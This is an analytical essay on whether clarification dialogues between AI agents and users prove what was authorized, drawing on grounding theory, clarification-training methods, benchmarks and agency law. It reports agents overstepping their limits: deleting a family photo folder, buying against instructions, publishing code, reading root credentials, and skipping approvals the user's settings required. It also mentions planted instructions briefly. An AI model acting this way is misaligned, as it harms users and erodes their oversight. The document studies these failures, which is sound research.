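# Clarification dialogues between AI agents and users as records of what was authorized

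## What a clarification dialogue is and what it would have to prove

An AI agent is a system that takes actions for someone, such as buying, deleting or sending things. Before acting, it can ask that person what they want or allow. The question and answer make up a clarification dialogue, and the stored exchange is a clarification record. If the action turns out badly, the record may be the best evidence of what the person permitted, and an auditor, a court or a payment service may have to decide how much weight to give it.

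In a constructed example, a user writes to an agent, "Cancel the subscriptions I don't use." The agent asks, "Shall I cancel everything you haven't opened in 90 days?" The user says yes. The agent then cancels several subscriptions, including a cloud storage plan that the user had never opened but that had been backing up their laptop every day. Recovering the files costs $400. Did the user's yes authorize that cancellation?

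Going by the wording, it seems so. The agent asked about "everything", the user had not opened the plan in 90 days, and the user agreed. But the user had first mentioned subscriptions they don't *use*, and a plan that backs up a laptop every day is in use in any ordinary sense. The agent replaced "use" with "opened in 90 days", perhaps because an account history shows when someone last opened a service but not whether they would miss it. The change is easy to overlook because both descriptions usually fit the same subscriptions, and a user who had forgotten about the backups had no reason to question the word "opened".

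### Principals, questions and scope

The *principal* is the person or organization on whose behalf an agent acts, here the user. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research on AI agents, describe the principal as the party that grants legitimate authority and an objective. They distinguish the principal from a human operator, who may handle approvals for the principal, and from people who delegated nothing but are affected by the agent's actions. The subscription example is simpler than many real cases because one person fills all of these roles.

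A *clarifying question* is one the agent asks the principal, before acting, about what the principal wants or allows. In an *approval request*, the agent asks for a yes or no to one specific action it is about to take. Some software treats the two separately. Anthropic's developer documentation, for example, describes two situations in which its Claude models stop and wait for a person. In one, Claude is about to use a tool, for instance to run a command or delete a file, and the developer's application lets the person allow or refuse it. In the other, Claude needs direction on a task that it could do in several valid ways, so it asks up to four multiple-choice questions with two to four options each. Claude writes the questions and options, and the application displays them and returns the person's selections. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for working with a user's files, the user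 must answer an approval request by selecting "Allow" before the agent permanently deletes anything.

The question about the subscriptions falls somewhere between the two. The user can answer it with a yes or no, like an approval request, but it doesn't name a subscription. The user approves a rule for choosing which subscriptions to cancel, and the agent then applies it out of the user's sight. If the agent had asked "Shall I cancel your cloud storage plan?", the same one-word answer would have been much better evidence of what the user authorized.

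*Authorization scope* is the set of actions the principal has allowed for a task. *MobileGrail* (2026), a paper on safety checks for agents that operate phone apps, offers a workable rule for where the scope ends. The user's request fixes the operations the agent may perform, and information the agent finds later may supply details for those operations but cannot add new ones. For example, an agent entering a calendar event may take the address from a booking confirmation. If the same confirmation contains an instruction to forward the user's itinerary to an outside address, the agent has no authority to follow it. Under this rule, even a user's instruction to "do what Ella tells you" does not by itself authorize a transfer to Ella's account.

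The rule seems to favour the agent in the subscriptions case. The user asked for the operation, cancelling, but left blank which subscriptions to cancel, and the agent filled in that blank with the user's agreement.

### Where intent and authorization come apart

*Intent* is what the principal wanted, which may differ from what their words allowed. The user in the example wanted to stop paying for things that were doing no good. On that reading, the cancellation was within the authorization scope, or at least arguably so, but against the user's intent.

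*Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (Wagman, 2026) describes a more expensive failure of the same kind. A user asks an agent to plan a family vacation for up to $5,000. The agent books nonrefundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, and it accepts a counteroffer from the airline's own agent that drops the checked bags. The user had authorized every payment, and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered. Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, concludes that permission to spend money does not include permission to make judgment calls.

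The mismatch can also run the other way. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Emily asks her agent to look through her work inbox and suggest which messages she could archive or delete. The agent returns with suggestions, but it has already archived some threads and deleted a few messages without asking. Emily finds that the deleted messages were promotions, which she might well have deleted herself. The agent still exceeded its authority, because she had asked only for suggestions.

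Zhang and colleagues built a test for agents around this idea. Each task comes with an "authorization contract" in three parts: the principal's instruction, the criteria for completing the task, and a list of actions that the instruction did not authorize. An agent that takes a listed action has exceeded its authority even if no harm follows, and being able to delete a file does not count as permission to delete it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) makes the same distinction. Its examples of overreach include phoning an airport when the task did not call for it and reading a user's bank activity to help with a trip budget. An agent would try these actions partly because they might be useful.

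An agent's permissions should sometimes conflict with what a user wants. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, distinguish getting an agent to follow a user's goals and values from setting permissions that restrict what the agent may do. A company's customer service agent deals with many people whose goals are incompatible, and it cannot let each of them decide what it may do for them. A record of what a customer wanted therefore does not show what the company allowed.

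Some actions fall outside both. In February 2026 the investor Nick Davydov asked Claude Cowork to tidy his wife's desktop. The agent asked for permission to delete temporary Office files, and Davydov gave it, as dev.ua reported in *A man asked Claude Cowork to tidy up his wife's files* (2026). The agent then deleted a folder holding 15 years of family photographs, by Davydov's account while trying to rename it. Apple support pointed him to an iCloud feature that restores recently deleted files, according to NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* (2026). Permission to delete temporary Office files clearly didn't cover the photographs. The subscription case is harder because the wording there does cover the action.

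### Understanding well enough to go on

People in conversation check that they have been understood, through a process that Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, call *grounding*. One person presents an utterance, and the other accepts it by giving some sign of understanding, such as a nod, an "uh huh" or a fitting reply. In a conversation they quote, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She says "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she then answers no. On Clark and Brennan's account, he had uttered the question but had not managed to ask it until she understood him. The exchange can move on once both people believe that the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". That criterion depends on the purpose. Callers to directory enquiries often repeat a phone number back digit by digit, and Brennan, in *The Grounding Problem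 in Conversations With and Through Computers*, remarks that someone who hates being stood up in public will want strong evidence that the other person has understood the arrangement. Clark and Brennan accept that understanding "can never be perfect", and grounding requires only enough evidence for both people to carry on, which is a lower standard than proof.

A gap can therefore survive an exchange in which both sides behaved sensibly. Clark and Schaefer (1989), in *Contributing to Discourse*, imagine Ann saying "She's leaving", meaning that Connie is leaving her job. If Bob thinks that Connie is leaving her husband, their beliefs about what they have agreed start to diverge, and later remarks can widen the gap. The user and the agent are in much the same position after the yes about the subscriptions. Because the yes fits the question, it passes as a sign of understanding and gives neither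 side a reason to look again at the word "opened". Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, apply grounding theory to AI assistants and stress that the feeling of being understood, which may come from answering an assistant's questions, is separate from whether its answer is correct.

Clark and Brennan observe that the two partners, or even a third party, can review an email or a letter later. A typed dialogue can serve as evidence only because it leaves this kind of record. The user wanted to trim some bills and understood the question well enough for that, but an auditor deciding who bears a $400 loss needs more information and has only the same two lines to work from.

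### Four claims

For now, a person can often review an agent's action before it happens. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its agents pay merchants, in November 2026 with a human approving each purchase. Wagman expects that safeguard to disappear and thinks it should, arguing that an agent that needs approval for every purchase is just a faster checkout button. Users would then approve the instruction instead of the payment. If Wagman is right, the conversation beforehand will have to establish what the user authorized, as the click at checkout does now.

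Someone who produces a clarification record in a dispute may be offering it as proof of any of four claims:

1. The agent and the principal exchanged these words.
2. This person gave the answer.
3. The answer covered this action.
4. The answer reflected what the person wanted, and the question did not produce it.

Each needs different evidence, and a record can be excellent evidence for one and nearly worthless for another.

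Proving that the two sides exchanged these words mostly requires good record-keeping. The record needs the full text of the request, the question, the options on the screen and the answer, with times, in a form that exposes later changes. A "yes" in a log means little without the question before it. The agent's later account can't replace this record. In a case in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, a user of Google's Antigravity agent discovered that it had wiped an entire drive and asked whether he had ever given it permission. It replied that he "absolutely" had not. That may be true, since he was running it in a mode that executes commands without user input, but the model generated the reply after the event, and the opposite reply would have been no better as evidence. Zhu and Cai want checks on an agent's success and compliance to rest on evidence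 from outside "the model's own narrative". The same caution applies here, to users' accounts as well as agents'. The news accounts of the deleted photographs rest on Davydov's own posts, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441* (2026) words the case as an allegation.

Whether this person gave the answer is a question of identity. A login may identify an account, but several people can share an account or an unlocked laptop, so resolving a dispute may require evidence of who was at the keyboard. Software can also answer in the person's place. In the arrangement Anthropic describes, a user can approve an action and have the application remember the approval, so that matching actions skip the prompt next time. An action taken today may therefore rest on a decision from last month. Even if it is certain who answered, that person may not have been entitled to. Davydov, for example, gave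 the permission, but the desktop and the photographs were his wife's.

Anyone trying to show that a user's answer covered a particular action has to connect the exchange to that action and then interpret the words. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, gives an example where this connection is missing. A user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one. The retailer's record shows an order from the user's account, the agent provider's record shows the instruction not to buy, and the payment service's record shows the charge. All three may be accurate, but nothing in them ties the charge to the task. Longer tasks make this worse. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) notes that one high-level task can set off a cascade of smaller actions across several services and other agents, and that consent without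 a clearly defined scope can spread indefinitely.

In the subscription example, the connection is easy to establish, but the interpretation is hard. Agency law's rule for ambiguous instructions depends on what the agent could reasonably take the principal to mean. Much would depend on what "everything" referred to when the user said yes. If the screen showed a list that included the storage plan, the answer covered the plan. But if the agent drew up the list afterwards, the user had agreed to a description without seeing what it included.

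The claim that the answer reflected what the user wanted is the hardest to support, because most of the evidence for it lies outside the record. Wagman argues that a signature can prove what a user authorized, but not that the agent understood the user's preferences correctly, acted in the user's interest or was free of outside incentives. One test is to ask how the user would have answered a differently worded question, such as "Shall I cancel the plan that backs up your laptop?" If the user would have said no, then the original yes depended a good deal on the wording. This could happen by accident or through steering, where an agent's choice of whether, when or how to ask makes a particular answer more likely.

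An investigator would want to know whether the agent could see the daily backups when it wrote its question, whether anyone stood to gain from the cancellation, and what the user had said about backups at other times. The exchange contains none of this. It would read the same if the user had forgotten about the plan, had known about the backups and no longer wanted them, or had said yes without reading the question.

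## When agents ask, and what they leave unasked

A clarification record can only cover what the agent chose to ask about, so it helps to know what leads an agent to ask or stay silent. In the subscription example, the dispute over the $400 is hard to settle largely because the agent never asked about the cloud storage plan by name.

### The rule for asking

Researchers mostly judge the decision against a rule that goes back to work on the value of information in the 1960s. An agent should ask when it expects the answer to be worth more than the asking costs. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, a set of long office, programming and tool-use tasks with information removed, count three costs: the interruption, the delay while the work waits for a reply, and the trust that users lose in an agent that asks too much. In its simplest form the rule is

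ask if *p* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the agent's estimate of the chance that it is about to make a mistake, *L* is what the mistake would cost, and *c* is what it costs to ask.

Suppose the user has approved the 90-day rule and the agent is about to cancel the storage plan. If the agent estimates a 20% chance that the user would miss the plan, and recovering the files costs $400, the expected loss is $80. A question costs perhaps $2 of the user's time and patience, so the agent should ask, as it should at any estimate above 0.5%. But an agent that wrongly estimates the chance at 0.4% expects to lose only $1.60, so it cancels the plan without asking. Both agents correctly compare the expected loss with the cost of a question, but that comparison can't correct an estimate that is fifty times too low.

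The simple rule also assumes that the answer would prevent the mistake, but whether it would depends on the question. "Shall I cancel your cloud storage plan?" would probably have saved the user most of that $80. If the question about 90 days had a one in twenty chance of reminding the user of the backups, it was worth $4, which still justifies a $2 question. An agent can therefore satisfy the rule with a question that is unlikely to prevent the mistake. If the user says yes, the agent may then lower its estimate of the risk and see no need for a second question.

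Agents tend to ask questions where they have doubts, which is awkward for anyone who later relies on the record. When an agent is confident but wrong about what the user wants, it doesn't ask, so the record contains nothing on a point where a dispute is likely. An agent that is confident and right doesn't ask either. The absence of a question therefore doesn't show that the request was clear, or even that the agent noticed there was something to settle.

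On the tool-use tasks in LHAW, removing a single detail from the instructions cut five models' success rates from 87–100% to 45–61%. Letting the models question a simulated user raised those rates by 11 to 32 percentage points. Pu and colleagues also replaced details with vague phrases such as "the file", and found that these could be especially hard for agents, which often made confident but incorrect assumptions. The gap may be easier to notice when the detail is deleted altogether. "The subscriptions I don't use" is similarly vague, because nothing in it looks missing.

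### Teaching a model to ask

Research on clarifying questions is older than today's agents. In 2018, Rao and Daumé ranked candidate questions by how useful their answers were likely to be. AmbigQA, a collection of questions with more than one defensible answer, and ClariQ, a collection on clarifying questions in open-ended dialogue, followed in 2020. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) observe that older methods for writing questions focused on how to ask and took the decision to ask as given. That made some sense at the time because, as Pu and colleagues point out, asking has little downside in a short exchange, but an agent forty steps into a job has more to consider before asking.

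Li and colleagues' method, CIGAsk, trains a model to decide when to ask and to ask well. In one of their examples, a user wants to know a company's operating loss carryforward, and the table provided has figures for 2018 and 2019. A model working from a prompt alone asked, "Could you provide more context?" The user repeated the request, and the model gave a wrong total. The trained model asked which period the user meant, learned that it was the end of 2019, and gave the right figure.

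During training the model can think, ask or answer at each turn, while GPT-4o plays a user and knows what that user meant. The model earns a reward for a correct final answer and a separate reward for each useful question. Li and colleagues call the latter *counterfactual information gain*. To calculate it, a frozen copy of the model, which training leaves unchanged, estimates the probability of the correct answer with the user's reply in the conversation and again with the reply deleted:

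gain = log P(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(correct answer | conversation without it)

If the reply about 2019 raises the probability from 20% to 80%, the gain is the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.39. The method multiplies this by 0.3, giving the question a score of about 0.42. If the reply only repeats the request, the probability doesn't change and the question scores zero. Freezing the copy matters because a model that scored its own questions would change its scoring as it learned. When Li and colleagues allowed the scoring to change, the share of ambiguous requests on which the model asked fell from 87% to 23%.

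A model can't be rewarded for a question it never asks, so CIGAsk adds a bonus for recognizing ambiguity. The bonus depends on labels that mark each training request as ambiguous or clear.

| | Model asks | Model does not ask |
|---|---|---|
| Request labelled ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Request labelled clear | −0.3 | 0 |

Li and colleagues tested CIGAsk on PACIFIC, a collection of questions about financial tables, with answers scored from 0 to 1. A seven-billion-parameter model scored 0.795 with CIGAsk. After ordinary training on examples, the same model had scored 0.581 and never asked a question. Prompting it to decide for itself when to ask also worked badly, because it asked for clarification on 33% of the ambiguous requests and 41% of the clear ones. With CIGAsk, it asked on 87% of the ambiguous requests and 26% of the clear ones. Removing the ambiguity bonus cut the 87% to 17%. Removing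 the reward for useful questions left the model asking fairly often, but its answers after asking got worse.

Those percentages make the method look a little better than it is, because only about 16% of PACIFIC requests are ambiguous. In every hundred requests, the model would ask about roughly 14 ambiguous ones and 22 clear ones, so most of its questions would be unnecessary. A version built on a different model, Gemma-2-9B, did much better, asking about only 3% of the clear requests. All the models were small, and the main one, Qwen2.5, dates from 2024. The results also depended on the simulated user. When a weaker model played that role, the trained model asked about just 46% of the ambiguous requests. Li and colleagues checked eight cases of the weaker model's replies and found a fitting reply in only one. All these tests involved finding an answer, and no agent deleted or bought anything.

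Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, apply a similar reward to agents that use tools in simulated retail and airline service. A separate model, the clarifier, looks at the result of each tool call and decides whether to ask the user a question. It earns a reward when the user's reply raises the probability it assigns to the user's true goal. Across five agents this raised the success rate by 3.7% and added 0.3 steps to a task on average. Deng and colleagues had to make their simulated user strict, because one that volunteered everything would let the clarifier earn rewards with generic questions. Asking after a tool call is soon enough if the call only looked something up, but too late if it cancelled a subscription.

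A model can also be made to ask more questions without extra training. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, has the agent write down two numbers at every step, one for how much the user's request leaves open and one for its confidence that the next action will help. If its doubt about the request reaches 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the agent must ask. A single confidence score would combine the two. The subscription agent could be nearly certain that its next click would cancel the plan and still be unsure what the user meant by "use", and only the doubt about "use" is a reason to ask.

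Matsnev tested this on five models with shopping and household tasks, half of them deliberately vague. He gave each method a score combining how many of the vague tasks the agent caught with how many of its questions were warranted. On the household tasks, splitting the uncertainty scored 73% higher than using a single confidence number. Results varied widely between models. GPT-5.1 caught 48% of the vague household tasks but only about 11% of the vague shopping tasks. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 cut the household figure to under 4%, so a single setting can determine whether most of the record exists.

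Matsnev's method is much easier to apply than CIGAsk because it needs no labelled data and works on commercial models that outsiders can't retrain. It reduces performance slightly, apparently because the agent puts effort into debating whether the request is clear. Its larger weakness is that it relies on the model's own estimate of its uncertainty without correcting it, whereas CIGAsk uses the labels to do so. GPT-5.1's confidence in its actions exceeded its actual success on all five of Matsnev's benchmarks. The agent with the 0.4% estimate is hypothetical, but overconfidence of that general kind is well within what he measured.

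Before it acts, the agent writes down a number for its doubt about the request, with an explanation. These notes could have a use that Matsnev doesn't discuss. If whoever runs the agent keeps them, an auditor could read them even where the agent asked the user nothing. They could help show how the agent interpreted the request, but not that the user agreed.

### How often agents ask

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave three models from late 2025 a set of underspecified office tasks and a tool for questioning a simulated user. Each model ran 100 sessions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. All three companies have since released newer models, so the percentages are a poor guide to what agents do now. The spread between the models is more interesting, because it shows that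 whether there was any dialogue to store depended on the model, even on the same tasks.

Asking more often was not associated with better results. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 3% of its sessions and Claude in 11%, though the models differ in too many ways for this comparison to show much about the effect of asking questions. Late questions may have contributed to the low success rates, since on average GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through the work and Claude asked its first halfway through.

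In a separate experiment, Gulati and colleagues supplied the missing information themselves at fixed points. On short tool-use tasks with an unclear goal, agents that never learned the goal succeeded at least once in three tries on 40% of tasks. Telling them the goal a tenth of the way through raised this to 78%, but telling them halfway through raised it only to 44%. Information about which data to use stayed useful longer, until about the midpoint. A late question is also weaker evidence of authorization, because the answer can't show that the agent had permission for the many actions it had already taken.

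*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models, including two versions of GPT-5.6, on 48 tasks. Each model ran in four *harnesses*, the software that supplies a model with context and operates its tools. Every task came in a complete version and in versions where the goal, the context or the constraints (limits on what the agent could do or look at) were vague or missing. Across 20,160 runs, how readily the agents asked for clarification depended heavily on what was unclear.

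| What was unclear | Runs with a question when it was vague | Runs with a question when it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 13.2% | 31.8% |
| Context | 11.7% | 15.6% |
| Constraints | 5.8% | 4.9% |

The agents often asked what they should produce but rarely asked what they were allowed to touch, which matters more for a record of authorization. This is probably because an agent can keep working without knowing a restriction but gets stuck without a goal. With the constraints missing, agents completed 77.5% of runs, slightly more than with full instructions, and every completed run broke at least one of the missing constraints. Huang and colleagues had removed those constraints from the instructions, so the agents can hardly be blamed for breaking them, but some of the material should have made them hesitate. In three runs of a task to create a storage bucket (a container for files on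 a cloud service), agents without the restrictions read an account profile and a packet of root credentials. In the matching runs with full instructions, agents left both alone.

Nobody answered the agents' questions in these runs, so Huang and colleagues had to estimate the effect of answers by assuming that each agent that asked would then have performed as well as it did with full instructions. On that assumption, the success rate rose by 24 points when the goal was missing but by only 3 points when the constraints were missing, mostly because so few agents had asked about constraints.

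How often agents asked for clarification depended more on the harness than on the model. Agents in the NullClaw harness asked in an average of 26.6% of the underspecified runs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses. An auditor who knows only which model was running therefore cannot tell much about how likely the agent was to ask.

### AuthorizationBench

The most direct evidence on whether asking keeps an agent within its authority comes from AuthorizationBench, a test that Zhang and colleagues built around authorization contracts and published in October 2026. They started from 44 documented cases in which an agent had gone beyond a user's instruction. In one contract, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and lets it consult a forum. The agent completes the task if it reports the correct fix, and the contract lists posting through the user's account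 as unauthorized. In one run, the agent completed the task but exceeded its authority by publishing sensitive code in a forum reply.

Zhang and colleagues expanded the 44 cases to 286 tasks by changing the setting, the stakes or the pressure on the agent. The tasks covered ten fields, including travel, finance and healthcare. They ran every task with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, at low and high reasoning effort and in three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs. In every task, the agent had the technical means to take the unauthorized action but could finish without it. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, read each run and judged whether a listed action had occurred. A human checked 100 of these judgments and agreed with 97.

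The agent took an unauthorized action in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across combinations of model, effort and harness, and extra reasoning made almost no difference overall. Agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures, such as a vague instruction or an urgent-looking item next to the ones the user had mentioned, than when they met malicious instructions planted in their material (23.5% versus 17.6% of runs in matched pairs of tasks). The true rates may be higher, since Zhang and colleagues counted only the actions on their lists.

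In about a third of the runs, the agents consulted the user before finishing. Of those runs, 14.0% included an unauthorized action, compared with 21.6% of the rest. The difference remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for model, harness, reasoning effort and field.

This association does not establish that asking made the runs safer. A run in which the agent noticed something doubtful may have been safer whether or not it asked. Tasks whose limits are easy to see would also produce more questions and fewer violations, and the adjustment did not compare runs of the same task. The association also varied by model. Claude Sonnet 5 at low effort asked in 40% of its runs, and it overstepped about as often when it asked (15.3%) as when it didn't (16.8%). Gemini 3.8 Flash seldom asked, but it overstepped in only 3 of the 143 runs in which it did ask.

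The simulated user is another reason for caution, because it followed something close to a script. It had one fixed intention, approved proposals that fitted it, refused any action on the unauthorized list however the agent justified it, and never widened the permission. Real people give incomplete instructions, change their minds, and may agree to something because of how the agent put it. Zhang and colleagues want studies with real principals before anyone treats the result as evidence that asking helps.

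Among the runs with an unauthorized action, 313 contained at least one question to the user. In 214 of these, the agent asked only after it first overstepped. In the other 99, it asked something beforehand and overstepped anyway. A log that contains a question, an answer and an action is therefore weak evidence of permission until someone checks the order of events and what the question was about.

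### Permission prompts in commercial agents

In commercial products, the developer partly determines when an agent asks by choosing which actions trigger an approval request. Michael and Roesner tested five such agents in May and June 2026 and found that these choices varied widely, sometimes within one product. In its chat mode, ChatGPT requested approval for every action covered by a permission, and they found no way to turn this off. In its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, they found no way to set permissions at all, and the agent freely took actions that required permission in chat mode, such as opening Gmail.

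The Claude chatbot offered three settings for each permission: "Always allow", "Blocked" and "Needs approval". It created an email draft without showing a prompt even though "Needs approval" was selected, and the browser's console showed that the software had marked the request as needing no approval. Michael and Roesner concluded that a model sometimes reviews actions in the user's place without telling the user. An investigator who found "Needs approval" in the account's settings could easily assume, wrongly, that a person had approved the draft. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, also had an automatic reviewer, but it was an explicit setting that was off by default.

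These products change quickly, so some details may already be out of date, but the pressure to ask less is unlikely to go away. Michael and Roesner also surveyed 21 permission systems, most of them from research papers. Five predict what to permit from context instead of using the user's stated preferences, so an agent can have a permission that nobody expressed.

### Questions for the task and questions for a dispute

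The training methods described above reward a question according to how much its answer helps with the task. Suppose a model trained with CIGAsk already gives the correct answer a probability of 98%, and the user's confirmation would raise it to 99%. The gain is about 0.01, and if the request is labeled "clear", the model loses 0.3 for asking. Such training discourages a model from asking people to confirm what it already believes.

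An auditor would often want confirmations. In Gulati and colleagues' sessions, GPT-5.2 asked, among other things, whether to use first-quarter data for the fiscal year or the calendar year. The answer probably improves the report, but it doesn't affect what the agent is allowed to do. In the subscription case, the useful question would have named the plan and mentioned the backups. A confident agent expects to learn almost nothing from the reply, but a yes would have settled most of the argument over the $400, and a no would have prevented the loss.

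The rule for asking could also count the value of having the answer on record. The overconfident agent values the question at $1.60, just short of the $2 it costs to ask. Say there is also a 1% chance of a later dispute, perhaps because the user forgets having wanted the cancellation, and that a clear answer on record would save $100 in resolving it. That adds $1, which brings the question's value to $2.60, so the agent should ask.

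None of the methods described here includes such a term, and adding one would create a new problem. The user is the one interrupted, while much of the benefit may go to the company that has to defend the agent's action. A company concerned only with protecting itself would have its agents ask about nearly everything, and users who face too many prompts often grant more than they should, as Michael and Roesner note.

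## What an answer authorizes under agency law

Courts had to decide what vague instructions permit long before people gave such instructions to software. The rules they developed form the law of agency, which applies when one person acts for another, as a broker does for an investor or a bank does when it makes a customer's payment. In the United States, the most convenient statement of these rules is the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of judge-made law that courts need not follow but often do. DeMott, in *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law*, finds only minor differences between the states, and English courts apply much the same ideas.

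Whether any of this applies to an AI system is a separate, harder question. The simpler case to start with is a human agent who received the request to cancel unused subscriptions, asked about the 90 days, heard "yes" and cancelled the storage plan.

### What the agent could reasonably believe

An agent has *actual authority* for an act if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes, based on what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it. Because this definition doesn't depend on the principal's private wishes, a user who types "yes" while thinking of something else may still have authorized the act.

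Authority is *express* when the principal has directed the act in words, and *implied* when the act is a necessary or incidental step. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier*, a law firm's article from October 2025, illustrates express authority with an instruction to buy two tickets for a particular concert at up to $400 each. Its example of implied authority is a standing request for the user's regular groceries every Sunday, which leaves the agent some discretion. In Open Casebook's *Agency*, a teaching text, a driver taking a package across the country may buy gasoline on the principal's account but not a games console.

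If the user had said yes to a human agent, the agent would have had implied authority to log in and click through the confirmation screens. Losing the backups is less obviously incidental to the cancellation. In a similar exercise from the teaching text, a photographer lets a business manager endorse and deposit checks, and one check has a line on the back that turns the endorsement into a release of all claims against the payer. The manager understands the job as only banking checks. On the definition above, the manager has no actual authority to give up the photographer's claims, even though endorsing the check was part of the job. Cancelling the storage plan likewise did more than stop a monthly charge, which was all the user had in mind.

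The Restatement passage reprinted in Open Casebook sets out two steps for interpreting a principal's words. If the agent knows what the principal means, that meaning governs. Otherwise, the agent must interpret the words as a reasonable person in the same position would, considering the context, any circumstances the agent has notice of, and the agent's duty of loyalty.

Whether "everything you haven't opened in 90 days" includes the storage plan depends on those circumstances. Suppose the account page showed that a backup had finished that morning. A reasonable person would see that the plan was in use and remember that the user had asked to cancel things they don't use, so they would hardly conclude that the user wanted to cancel this one. If the dialogue were the same but the page showed only a price and a last-opened date, the agent's belief would look reasonable and the user's yes would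 cover the plan.

The test applies when the agent acts, which may be later than when the user answers. Suppose the agent finds a warning on the storage company's cancellation page that the company will erase the user's files. Under the American Law Institute's rules, authority ends once circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree. Agency law goes further than MobileGrail's rule against adding new operations, because later information can also remove permission for something the user approved.

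### When the agent wrote the words

The agent wrote "everything you haven't opened", and the user only agreed to it. The yes can still confer authority, since a principal can express a wish by agreeing to someone else's words. But a court should consider who chose the words when interpreting the yes. The agent knew that the user had said "use", and chose to replace it with "opened". DeMott describes a duty to make reasonable efforts to give the principal facts that are material to the agent's work, and treats loyalty as the benchmark for interpreting instructions. An agent that knew about the backups and left them out of the question could hardly rely on the user's ignorance to show that its own reading was reasonable.

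The closest precedent is probably the Supreme Court of Colorado's *Smith v. Union Savings & Loan Ass'n* (1935). A Wyoming lender was preparing a $3,000 loan on a Colorado property, and its letters to its local agent, Smith, were unclear about which taxes and city charges he should pay off first. Smith wrote back that he would take care of the unpaid taxes, including all special assessments "that fall due during the year 1931". The lender sent $551.60 without comment. Smith paid out $557.96, which covered the overdue taxes but only the current installments of the paving and sewer charges. After the borrower defaulted, the lender sued for $427.62 plus interest, arguing that Smith had not followed its instructions. The court found the instructions ambiguous and Smith's reading reasonable, so the lender bore the loss.

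The agent in the subscription example has a better case than Smith on one point, because its principal said yes and his merely failed to object. Its case is weaker on most other points. Smith's letter stated the limit that later caused the trouble, and the lender could have spotted the difference because it already had the borrower's application, which listed the full balances. The user who was asked about 90 days could not have spotted the problem unless they happened to remember that the storage plan worked without anyone opening it.

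### When the agent should go back and ask

An agent who honestly and reasonably understands an unclear instruction in one sense may act on it, a rule Lord Leggatt restated in the UK Supreme Court's *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023). He also quoted a 1983 judgment in which Robert Goff said that where an ambiguity is "patent on the face of the document", it may well be right for the agent to seek clarification first, especially with modern communications and "if time permits". An AI agent can message its user in seconds, so lack of time will seldom excuse it from asking, although the user may be asleep and slow to reply.

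In a 1926 English case, a customer's telegram told a bank to stop a cheque, giving the right payee and amount but the wrong cheque number. The bank paid the cheque the customer meant to stop. The Court of Appeal held that the mismatch should have prompted the bank to ask. The House of Lords didn't doubt that a bank owes such a duty but found no breach on the facts. The subscription exchange contains a similar mismatch, since "don't use" and "haven't opened" point to different answers for the storage plan. An agent that noticed this should have asked again.

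A bank must inquire about possible fraud only when it has reasonable grounds for suspicion, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Tacking fraud a duty of inquiry or a duty if on inquiry* (2026), a commentary on *Philipp*. But the standard is what a reasonable agent would have noticed, so an agent's own confidence is no defense. The hypothetical agent that put the chance of a mistake at 0.4% was honest, but the rule also requires it to meet that standard.

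The instruction in *Philipp* was clear. Fraudsters had persuaded Fiona Philipp and her husband to move £700,000 to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. The bank telephoned her before each of the two payments, and each time she confirmed that she wanted to go ahead. The UK Supreme Court held that the bank had no duty to refuse a payment that its customer had unequivocally authorized, even if it had reason to suspect that someone was deceiving her. Her confirmations were good evidence that she had authorized the payments, but very poor evidence of what she would have wanted had she known the facts. Because outsiders deceived her, the decision is much weaker support for an agent whose own question misled its principal.

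### Silence and "do whatever you think best"

Smith's case shows that silence can confirm an agent's reading of an instruction, but silence is much weaker as a source of new authority. The lender had already engaged Smith to handle the loan and was exchanging letters with him about it, so he could expect the lender to correct a misunderstanding. Suppose instead that an agent messages a user, "I'll also close your old email account unless you object," and gets no reply. A reasonable agent would not take that silence as permission, because the user never asked for the account to be closed and may not have seen the message.

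"Do whatever you think best" grants discretion, but only within the task. In reply to the question about subscriptions, it would let the agent choose which ones to cancel but not take out new ones. It also makes the parties more likely to argue about whether the agent took reasonable care. The UK Supreme Court explained that a duty of reasonable care can apply where instructions leave some latitude, for instance where a customer lets the bank choose how to transfer money. An agent that cancels the storage plan under an open-ended permission may have acted within its authority but still have been careless in not checking what the plan did.

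A user's answer must meet a higher standard when the agent has a conflict of interest. Suppose the agent would earn a commission if the user moved to a rival storage service. Under the American Law Institute's rule on consent, the user's agreement excuses the conflict only if the agent acts in good faith, deals fairly and discloses the material facts. The consent must also concern a specific act, or a type of act that the user could reasonably expect. "Whatever you think best" probably would not meet these requirements, and neither would a yes to a question that leaves out the commission.

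### What the storage company could assume

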